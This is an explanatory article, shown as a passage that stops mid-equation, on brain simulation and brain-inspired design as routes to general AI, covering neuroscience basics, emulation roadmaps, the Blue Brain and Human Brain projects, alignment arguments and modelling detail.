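# Brain simulation and mammalian brain design as routes to artificial general intelligence

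## Brains, artificial intelligence and three ways of learning from the brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and carry out roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Brain simulation and mammalian brain design are two proposed routes to it. In brain simulation, researchers would build a computer model of a nervous system detailed enough to behave as the living tissue does. In mammalian brain design, they would work out how mammalian brains learn and what drives them, then write software that uses the same principles without copying any individual animal's brain. Some advocates expect that a machine built either way would have enough in common with people to be easier to trust.

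Few people work on brain emulation, the most demanding form of the first route, in which a model reproduces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on it directly, and no more than about 5,000 including neighbouring work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

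### Neurons, synapses and the chemistry around them

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells, combines them and passes a signal on. Its membrane keeps a small voltage between the inside and the outside, and inputs push that voltage up or down. In most neurons, once the voltage climbs past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and a pulse of about a millisecond, called a spike, runs down a long fibre, the axon. Spikes from one neuron are all about the same size, so the neuron signals a stronger input by firing more of them. Neurons in the human cortex often average between half a spike and four spikes a second at rest, while some sensory neurons in the fly can exceed 200. A few nervous systems mostly do without spikes. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, most neurons seem to signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly.

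A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving cell either more or less likely to fire. Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, pores that let current flow directly from cell to cell. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

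Learning and memory depend on plasticity, which is the strengthening, weakening, formation and loss of synapses. Under one much-studied rule, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Over longer periods, neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. A connectome therefore records the wiring at one moment in an animal's life.

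Neuromodulators complicate things further. These chemicals, such as dopamine, change the way many neurons respond rather than carrying a message from one neuron to the next. The same circuit can respond differently to the same input depending on which modulators are present. Even the worm makes heavy use of neuromodulation. Its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, or about one for each of its neurons. These small signalling molecules act over seconds to hours.

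Most of the work on brain simulation concerns five animals. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, rounded.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ |

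Older accounts usually give the worm 302 neurons. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, came close to a full count for the fly, tracing 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them in the brain of a single female. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reviewed the studies behind the familiar human figure of 86 billion neurons and concluded that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. The difference between those two limits is more than the total number of neurons in 500 mice. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

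### General intelligence, alignment and goals

Definitions of AGI generally concern what a machine can do, not how it does it, so the machine need not work like a brain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues reached this position in 2023 after analysing nine earlier definitions and case studies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts psychologists' tests of people to measure ten abilities, from reasoning to long-term memory. Its scores, now well out of date, were 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, and both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

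By September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang had declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted, but the evidence it collects is strong. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), found that AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago but still falls short of others. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher and one of the doubters Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. People do not need to, which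 is one reason AI researchers are still interested in the brain.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people affected by it want and value. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that the usual definition covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour, but that research in practice deals only with behaviour, because scientists still cannot tell what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel a list of what a system could be aligned to, which runs from instructions through intentions, preferences and interests to values. A booking program told to find the cheapest flight can obey the instruction but defeat the intention by picking a flight with a thirty-hour stopover. Advocates of brain-based AI hope to align systems to values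 by building the mechanisms that give people values.

A highly intelligent machine might not arrive at decent values unless someone builds them in. The standard reason for thinking so is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have any amount of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, for example, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals a particular machine will have or how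 hard it would be to install good ones. Bostrom did think a sand-counter would be easier to make than a machine with human values.

In the same paper, Bostrom notes that a digital mind made directly from a human template could inherit that human's motives, and might keep some of them even after engineers had made it far more capable. He adds that the copying or the later enhancement could corrupt them. This possible inheritance is a large part of what makes brain-based AI attractive to people who worry about alignment. Under the orthogonality thesis, however, thinking as well as a person does not by itself make a machine care about what people care about. For a brain-based machine to have human motives, its builders must have copied whatever in the brain produces them.

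### Three senses of "brain-inspired"

People call very different things brain-inspired, and a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 helps to separate them. It describes any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical material that carries out the steps. A shop till and a child with a pencil can both solve the problem of adding up prices, but they use different steps and very different materials. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) stresses that one algorithm can also run on many kinds of hardware, and any plan to move a mind from tissue to silicon depends on this.

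In its loosest sense, "brain-inspired" means borrowing an idea from the brain. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's large language models, consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The ideas of connecting many units and of learning by adjusting the connections came from the brain, but very little else did. A typical network ranks near the bottom of the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade brain models, because it has one type of neuron, no spikes and little or no representation of time.

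A second group of researchers wants to copy the brain's algorithms and layout in ordinary code. They ask what learning rules the brain follows, what each part does and how the parts influence one another. Some propose imitating the mammalian division between a large learning cortex and the older regions beneath it.

The most literal way to learn from the brain is to copy its physical mechanism. A model that does this has equations for the voltages, ion channels and synapses of particular neurons, and its builders expect it to behave correctly once enough of the equations are right. In principle, they do not need to know what algorithm the brain runs.

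Marr's levels fit these three senses only roughly, because borrowing can happen at any level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some theorists would split the middle level into the algorithms and the architecture they run on. This is why "algorithms and layout" above names two things. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides the bottom level too, into the causal structure inside the system, the functions that belong to a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. Anyone copying the mechanism has to decide whether that includes a body.

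### Learning to avoid a shock, built three ways

Larval zebrafish learn to keep away from places where they have had electric shocks. Suppose that three teams each set out to build an artificial fish that learns to stay out of the dark half of a tank after being shocked there. (The three designs are illustrations and do not describe existing systems.)

The first team borrows. It writes a program that keeps a running value for each action and nudges the value after every try:

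new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The team sets the reward for a shock at −1 and the learning rate α at 0.5. The value of "enter the dark half" starts at 0 and falls to −0.5 after one shock, −0.75 after two and −0.875 after three. "Stay in the light" remains at 0, so the program now picks the light. When there are too many situations to list, an artificial neural network can estimate the values instead, as in the deep Q-network. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), by Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed, describes the deep Q-network at each of Marr's levels. As *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) summarises their account, the problem is to turn observations into the actions that earn the most reward, the algorithm is the learning rule, and the implementation is a set of software choices. None of these involves pain. If the team changes −1 to +1,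 the same program learns just as quickly to seek out shocks, a small example of the orthogonality thesis.

The second team copies the layout. It writes one fixed part, which detects a shock, makes the fish dart away and sends out a teaching signal. It then writes a separate learning part, which receives visual input from the tank and gradually learns to predict that signal. When the prediction is strong enough, the sight of darkness sets off the fixed part before any shock arrives. The team might add an alarm state that stops feeding and makes the fish quicker to startle, as a neuromodulator could. The team needs a correct account of what each part of the brain is for, but it doesn't need to know about ion channels and can leave other things out on purpose.

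The third team needs measurements of which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how each type of cell responds. A shock enters its model as current in simulated sensory cells, and nothing in the code assigns a value to darkness. If the model is good, repeated shocks alter the simulated synapses and the fish begins to turn away from the dark. If the team has missed a plasticity rule, or the modulator that switches that rule on, the fish may flinch at every shock and never learn. Even if the fish learns to avoid the dark, the team may be unable to explain why. The model would also reproduce whatever else the circuits do, including behavior the team doesn't want.

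### Two questions

All such proposals raise the question of whether copying a brain would yield general intelligence. The argument for this is that human brains are already generally intelligent, so a good enough copy ought to be too. The difficulty is defining "good enough", which the second and third teams would do differently.

The other question is whether the result would be safer than existing AI, most of which descends from the first team's approach. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might help, offers some reasons to think so. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore while mostly avoiding fatal mistakes, and cooperate, and they have experience of dealing with minds like their own. But humans also wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation, and the survey warns that a naive copy would reproduce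 all of this. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose copying selectively, which they think is most straightforward at Marr's upper two levels. They also warn that nobody can yet say which features of the brain matter for safety, so a model built only at those levels may leave out something essential. A detailed simulation is less likely to do so, but they expect one to be many years away and very inefficient to run, and it would give its builders much less control over which human traits it reproduced.

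## The argument that a simulated brain would be a general intelligence

The main attraction of brain simulation as a route to AGI is that someone who could copy a working brain closely enough would not need a theory of intelligence. People imagined doing this long before they had the tools. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, traces the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 pictured people replacing their brain cells with artificial ones. For the next sixty years, it was mostly novelists and philosophers who explored the subject.

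### Proposals and forecasts, 1989 to 2008

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, wrote the first careful engineering study, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989). He complained that decades of AI research had brought machines no closer to common sense, and that the missing breakthrough might come tomorrow or in several centuries. He argued that because natural brains already worked, taking one apart might be quicker than rediscovering its principles.

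Most of the paper is arithmetic. The thinnest nerve fibres Merkle wanted to follow are about 100 nanometres across, so he divided the human brain into 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes, each a tenth of that width. A machine would cut the brain into 70,000 slices, and a thousand electron microscopes would photograph every slice from some 300 angles over three years. The microscopes would cost half a billion dollars. Analysing the pictures would have cost $340 billion at 1989 prices, but the price of computing was falling about a hundredfold every decade, so Merkle expected the analysis to cost $34 million in twenty years. He concluded that a project costing about a billion dollars could map the brain's structure with the technology of 1999 to 2009. He said much less about how to measure what each cell does.

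Bruce McCormick of Texas A&M University wanted to cut and photograph brain tissue in one step. McCormick (2002), in *Development of the Brain Tissue Scanner*, described a light microscope that images the tissue at the edge of a diamond knife while the knife shaves off a layer half a micrometre thick. A mouse brain would produce 2.5 kilometres of ribbon, which McCormick expected to scan in about 100 hours. McCormick and Mayerich, in *Three-Dimensional Imaging Using Knife-Edge Scanning Microscopy*, gave the same time for a prototype, and a later grant record from the US National Science Foundation confirms that the prototype scanned whole mouse brains. However, it sampled the tissue every 300 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are around 50 nanometres wide, so a microscope like this can show where the cells are but not which ones connect.

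The roboticist Hans Moravec approached the problem from the computing side. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, a piece of brain tissue whose function engineers roughly understand. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected machines that fast to be cheap in the 2020s.

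Moravec estimated the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of a thousand neurons, and writing such programs requires knowing what that job is. His figure is often used in arguments for brain simulation, but it doesn't apply to simulation. It works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time for computing speed per dollar had shortened from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001. He expected another technology to take over when chips stopped shrinking. He thought that 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to emulate the brain. In an undated Computerworld interview, *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, he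 called it conservative to expect accurate simulations of every brain region by the late 2020s. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him when a working artificial brain would arrive, Kurzweil answered that he had always said 2029. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, had also combined brain capacity and hardware trends to make a case that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033.

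On 1 July 2005, the neuroscientist Henry Markram's institute in Lausanne and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project to simulate mammalian brains in biological detail. Markram (2006) hoped to see biological intelligence emerge from the interactions of neurons, as the properties of molecules emerge from atoms. He rejected models that represent each neuron as a single point. He argued that there are always many ways to engineer a given function, so a simple model that produces the right output may not be doing what the brain does.

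### The premises

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which both Merkle and McCormick attended. It is still the fullest statement of the argument, partly because its authors wrote down what would have to be true for the plan to work. Reduced to what matters for AGI, their assumptions come to five:

1. The activity of a human brain produces general intelligence.
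2. A computer can reproduce that activity.
3. There is a level of detail, somewhere above single atoms, at which a model captures everything that matters to behaviour.
4. Researchers can measure the brain's parts, and the rules by which those parts affect each other, without understanding how the whole brain works.
5. Scanners and computers will become good enough to do this for an entire human brain.

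If all five are true, somebody could eventually run a program with the abilities of a person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an emulation of one individual, with that individual's memories and skills. A species generic emulation would already count as AGI, so the argument is easier to defend than the hope of uploading oneself, which often accompanies it.

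### Bodies, childhoods and aeroplanes

The first premise seems true because people are generally intelligent and think with their brains. But a brain with no body and no upbringing would not do much. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that an emulation needs a simulated body in a simulated world. They estimate that simulating a body with about 600 muscles would take on the order of 10¹⁴ operations a second, and that simulating convincing surroundings would take several times that. Both figures are far smaller than what they expect the brain itself to need.

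Upbringing is a bigger difficulty. A scan of an adult brain would include whatever learning had left in the synapses, but a generic brain built from averages would have to develop and learn first. In a 2010 blog critique, *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, Clow recommends planning for that from the start. Clow thinks researchers are more likely to succeed by growing a mind in a system that develops through feedback from its surroundings than by creating one fully formed.

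A more damaging objection is that even if a simulated brain would be generally intelligent, engineers may have no reason to build one. Birds proved that heavy things could fly, yet aircraft have no feathers and do not flap. Similarly, the brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but not that copying a brain is the easiest way to get it. Merkle's paper contains the natural reply that copying makes sense when nobody knows the principles. AI researchers in 1989 had nothing comparable to the wind tunnels in which aircraft designers could measure lift.

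That reply was good in 1989 but is poor now, because GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, which meet some definitions of AGI, run on networks that borrow very little from biology. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed AI overtaking emulation among the things that could upset their forecasts. None of this makes the five premises false, but advocates can no longer claim that copying a brain would be the quickest way to AGI, and they need some other reason to prefer a copied mind.

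### What a computer can reproduce, and in how much detail

The physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known opponent of the second premise, has argued that human mathematical insight relies on quantum processes that no computer can carry out. Sandberg and Bostrom don't try to refute him, but assume that anything uncomputable in the brain makes no difference to behaviour. They add that building emulations would test this assumption, because a model that lacked something essential would visibly fail.

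A more practical worry is that chaos would prevent any simulation from tracking a particular brain for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in a model's starting state will grow until the model and the brain are doing different things. This hardly matters for AGI, because the model needs only to produce realistic thinking. A real brain is noisy too, and would not do exactly the same thing twice. Similarly, a climate model can produce realistic weather even though it cannot predict the weather on a given afternoon in 2050.

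Some philosophers object that a simulation of thinking isn't thinking, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. This may be a good point about consciousness, but it is a weak objection about AGI, which people define by what a machine can do. Unlike a storm, thought mostly produces information, and a simulation can produce that too, as a simulated calculator does when it gives correct sums.

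The third premise, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is much less secure. In their examples, a physicist can predict what a laser will do from equations for the light as a whole, ignoring the individual atoms, and a programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what happens to the ones and zeros, ignoring the electric currents. Turbulent fluids are different because small swirls keep altering large ones, so a model of only the large swirls gives the wrong answer. Emulation may be possible if brains are like lasers in this respect, but Sandberg and Bostrom concede that it isn't possible if brains are like turbulence at every scale.

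Some evidence supports the gloomier view. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decision by stimulating a single neuron, so small events can have large effects. Clow suspected that a model would have to track the shapes of important proteins, since in diseases such as BSE a misfolded protein can severely damage the brain. A reader replied in a comment that nobody doubts proteins matter, and that atoms matter too, but the question is whether a modeller can treat all neurons of one type as alike, lose some of the variation, and still predict how the brain behaves.

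Building an AGI may require a less detailed brain simulation than copying an individual would. People remain generally intelligent through a mild fever, a glass of wine and the loss of many neurons, which suggests but does not prove that intelligence does not depend on the exact position of every molecule. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought a model would need at least spiking neurons and perhaps the chemistry inside them. Two thought a coarser model would be enough, and two wanted protein-level detail, at least to begin with. No experiment has yet settled how much detail is needed.

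### Copying without understanding

The fourth premise gives the brute-force argument its name and most of its appeal. Under the heading "Little need for whole-system understanding", Sandberg and Bostrom propose that a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules that carry it from one moment to the next are enough to simulate it. Suppose the brain binds an object's colour and shape together by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A modeller who has never heard of this theory, but who models the neurons and their connections correctly, will still reproduce the rhythm.

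The local rules are hard to get right because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what they depend on. Slides from Janelia Farm, an American research campus that studies the fly brain, list some of the gaps. Electron microscope pictures of the fly do not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, receptors of different kinds look the same, and neuromodulators are missing. According to the slides, genetics will soon fix the first two problems. Merkle had been more hopeful about mammals, because excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the cerebral cortex usually look different and chemical stains can pick out particular molecules. But he admitted that biologists still had to develop many of the stains, and that using many of them on the same tissue might cause problems he had not considered.

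The modeller has to estimate anything the scan does not show, which is harder without understanding the whole system. If a model of a small circuit has only twenty unknown properties, and each can be either high or low, there are more than a million possible combinations. When the finished model behaves oddly, the modeller has little to go on without knowing what the circuit is for, which would quickly rule out most of these combinations. Several wrong settings may also cancel out, so that the model seems to work until it is used in a new situation.

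Sandberg and Bostrom recognize much of this. They write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because researchers need theories to decide which data to collect and to tell whether a simulation is working. They propose practising on small systems where biologists already know the right answer, such as a retina or a cluster of nerve cells in an invertebrate, and moving to larger systems only once the method works. Clow, who accepts their hypothesis, also expects that people will have to learn a lot more about the whole brain before they can tell which low-level facts matter.

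The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Researchers emulating a brain could perhaps do without a theory of intelligence, but they would need an excellent theory of neurons and synapses and a fair idea of what each circuit does. That is much less than understanding the mind, but nobody knows that much about any mammal's brain.

### What happened to the forecasts

Clow largely agreed with the roadmap about computers but thought scanning was close to impossible. He believed that slicing a brain thinly enough to expose every synapse would destroy at least half of what the scientists wanted to see. Slicing could work for a worm, which is only a few neurons thick. His readers also suggested photographing the tissue during the cutting, which McCormick's machine already did. Dorkenwald and colleagues have since shown that slicing works for an adult fly brain, whose wiring they mapped from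 thousands of thin slices under an electron microscope. But a human brain has the volume of about 30 million fly brains, and it is now 37 years since Merkle thought the job might take ten or twenty.

The computing forecasts are easier to check. Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of parts in a human brain by the computation needed to update each one. They then extended separate trends for ordinary computers and supercomputers to estimate when $1 million would buy enough speed to run the model in real time.

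| What the model includes | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| The same, with metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

The supercomputer dates are mistakenly based on a price of $1 million for Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008. Elsewhere the roadmap gives its price as about $100 million. The column makes more sense as a forecast of the fastest computer in the world at any price, and read that way it was fairly accurate. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, three years later than forecast. But it cost around $600 million, so the column was far off as a forecast of price. The more cautious trend came closer. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a budget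 of $1 billion would bring its dates forward by 19 years, which puts the 10¹⁸ machine in 2023.

Memory prices also fell more slowly than the roadmap predicted. It projected that by 2019, $1 million would buy 10,000 terabytes of working memory, enough to hold an electrical model of a human brain. At that year's prices of a few dollars a gigabyte, that much memory would have cost tens of millions of dollars.

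Between Roadrunner in 2008 and the American supercomputer El Capitan in November 2024, the top speed rose about 1,700-fold, or tenfold every five years. If that continued, some machine would reach 10²² operations a second around 2044. This is eleven years later than the date in the table, but it still fits the roadmap's rough conclusion that human emulation could be possible before mid-century if electrical models are enough. So a lack of computing power has not been what held emulation back. The cheap hardware Moravec forecast also arrived on time. In 2022 Nvidia sold a $1,600 graphics card that could do about 80 trillion simple operations a second, close to his figure for a whole human brain, but there was still no description of the brain to run on it. Kurzweil's accurate simulations of every brain region, due by the late 2020s, look set to miss their date for the same reason.

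### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Markram's projects have come closest to a full-scale test of the argument. Their first target was a small column of cortex from a two-week-old rat, half a millimetre wide and one and a half millimetres tall, with about 10,000 neurons. Markram's laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of such neurons in slices of living tissue. The team digitised the shapes of real cells, made varied copies of them, gave each type the ion channels that would reproduce its recorded behaviour, and connected the copies according to statistics on which types connect, how often and where.

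Critics thought the money would be better spent elsewhere. *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) reports that the computational neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski called the project "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Markram replied that this was why he wanted to model it, since building a thing is the best way to find out how it works. Lehrer wrote that the team had an accurate simulation of the column in under two years and that the sceptics had mostly been wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the same simulation in an appendix that year and marked it "Not documented?"

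Markram's promises grew faster than his model. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. According to Sarma, Safron and Hay's *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), the project aimed to extend the Blue Brain approach to the entire human cerebral cortex.

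Within a year, in July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, which hundreds more later signed. They wrote that the project was too narrow and badly governed, objected that its leaders had dropped much of the research on cognition from the core plan, and threatened a boycott unless an independent review fixed these problems. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015. Markram and the rest of the small executive board lost control, and the project shifted towards building shared tools for neuroscience.

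The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain, a public platform for data and simulation software, two large computers with brain-inspired hardware, and thousands of papers. It did not produce a simulated human brain or anything close to one. Blue Brain continued separately with Swiss funding until the end of 2024. Its main result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue, although the team had not tuned it to do so. It had no body and no task, so it could not be tested for intelligence.

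This history refutes Markram's timetable. It is less useful as a test of the five premises, although people often treat it as a refutation of brain simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to scan one brain and copy its actual connections. Blue Brain never had such a scan, so it filled in the connections from averages. If cortex stores knowledge in the particular pattern of its synapses, a statistically typical piece of cortex will show realistic activity but contain none of that knowledge. Given the data Blue Brain had, both believers and sceptics would have predicted that it would not produce a mind.

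The project's record counts against the idea that a modeller can start with computing power and let understanding emerge. The team had the money and the supercomputer from early on, but still spent most of its effort finding, estimating and reconciling measurements. The fourth premise is weakest on this point. The open letter concerned the project's scope and management, and its signatories took no position on whether a complete emulation would think.

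### Starting with the worm, the fly and the zebrafish

Sarma and colleagues were sympathetic to Blue Brain but thought AI researchers had heard too much about mammalian cortex and too little about simpler animals. Only the first of their paper's three claims concerns simulation as a route to more capable AI. The claim is roughly that simple animals do things that are hard for AI, and that if researchers simulate those animals' nervous systems in virtual bodies and surroundings, they can study how the biology does these things and use the design.

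The examples are the fruit fly, the zebrafish and the *C. elegans* worm, which is capable of simple learning and memory despite its tiny nervous system. The fly has no cerebral cortex, yet the paper rates its navigation as easily a match for that of the best self-driving vehicles of 2018, while using a minuscule fraction of the power. OpenWorm, an international volunteer project, already had simulated neurons driving simulated muscles along the worm's body, and a project called Neurokernel was attempting something similar for the fly brain.

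The simulations include bodies for two reasons. First, if a scientist adds a drug to the model, it is easier to see that the animal has started moving strangely than to interpret the voltages of a hundred thousand cells. Second, bodies could help researchers test a hypothesis about intelligence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people learn a new concept from a few examples, whereas the AI of 2018 needed a great many, and they suggest that human concepts may depend on a lifetime of seeing, moving and touching. Researchers could test this by changing a simulated animal's body or surroundings and seeing how this affects its learning.

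Sandberg and Bostrom had also put a worm or an insect before the mouse, and in 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate. But they treated the worm as practice for simulating a human, whereas Sarma and colleagues see the small animal as useful in its own right, as a platform on which AI researchers can keep the parts of a design that work and drop the "constraints of biological realism". Their plan therefore aims to understand the brain, which the brute-force argument tried to avoid having to do. It also needs much less scanning and computing power, and less would be lost if it failed.

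Simulating a small animal's brain lacks the guarantee that made the original argument attractive, which is that a perfect copy of a human brain would be generally intelligent if the five premises hold. A perfect copy of a fly's brain would have only a fly's abilities, so reaching AGI this way depends on finding principles in small brains that still work in much larger systems. The paper presents this as a hope and gives no example of an AI method that came from such a simulation. Part of its motivation has also dated, since large language models can now pick up many new tasks from a few examples without ever having had a body. The fly still uses impressively little power and data, but whether a simulation can capture that efficiency depends on whether models of these small animals behave like the animals, which has proved hard to achieve even for the worm.

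## How much biological detail a simulation needs and what it costs to compute

A model can behave like a brain without working like one. Researchers call a model that matches only the behaviour a simulation, and one that also matches the inner workings an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom define both with a little algebra. They treat a brain as a system with an internal state x. A rule f takes that state and the current inputs I and gives the state a moment later, and a second rule g turns the state into outputs O, such as speech or movement:

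x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its states also change by the same rule as the brain's, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so small errors would grow and no model would strictly meet either definition for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

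Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up. They write that an emulation would find the memory itself or report that there wasn't one.

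The language model doesn't meet the formal definition of an emulation because its internal numbers don't correspond one-to-one with anything in the writer's neurons. A longer diary would improve the imitation but wouldn't create that correspondence. The example slightly favors emulations, though, because people invent childhood memories in good faith and a faithful emulation would invent the same ones. The test should be whether the model makes the same mistakes as the writer on questions the diary never covered.

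A good enough simulation would do if the only goal were AGI. The hope that a brain-based machine would inherit human motives depends more heavily on emulation, because a model that only matches past behaviour gives little assurance about how it will behave in new situations.

Zanichelli and colleagues also propose minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation. The web edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reduces these to five. The model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, take its connections from an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types, represent each neuron by at least a point model (one that ignores the cell's shape), and run on the timescale of spikes. For a "whole brain", the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, while the full report requires 90% of the neurons.

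A model could meet all five requirements and still be inaccurate. It could also be unable to learn, because the list doesn't include plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom's species generic emulation must have the full human capacity for learning, so a minimal emulation of a human brain might fall well short of AGI.

### Eleven levels of detail

A simulation can have the same internal dynamics as a brain at one level of description and different dynamics at another. For example, a model that reproduces the brain's spikes but gets its chemistry wrong emulates its electrical signalling, but not its cells. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven such levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop.

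| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
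| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | The way proteins assemble into larger complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

From level 4 down, each level mostly adds to the one above it. Models further down need more computing power and a huge quantity of simple data, such as the positions of molecules. Models further up need less computing power but more understanding, because nobody can replace a brain region with a program without knowing what the region does.

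The consensus in the workshop's informal poll was level 4 to level 6 on this scale. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what makes one brain different from another. He expected that the effects of ion channels, chemical messengers inside cells and randomness at synapses would probably require level 6 or more detail. These were informed guesses, and the level needed may vary across the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that an emulator of an old computer can do its arithmetic by any convenient method, but may have to model the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. They also expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because early modellers would not yet know what they could safely leave out.

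### Equations for a neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a level 4 model, is among the simplest that produce spikes. It has one voltage for the whole cell. Let V be that voltage, measured from its resting level, and let D be the level that a steady input would eventually push it to if the neuron never fired. Then

τ dV/dt = D − V

where the time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and returns V to zero.

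Suppose that τ is 20 milliseconds, the threshold is 20 millivolts and D is 30 millivolts. Starting from rest, the voltage follows

V(t) = 30 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

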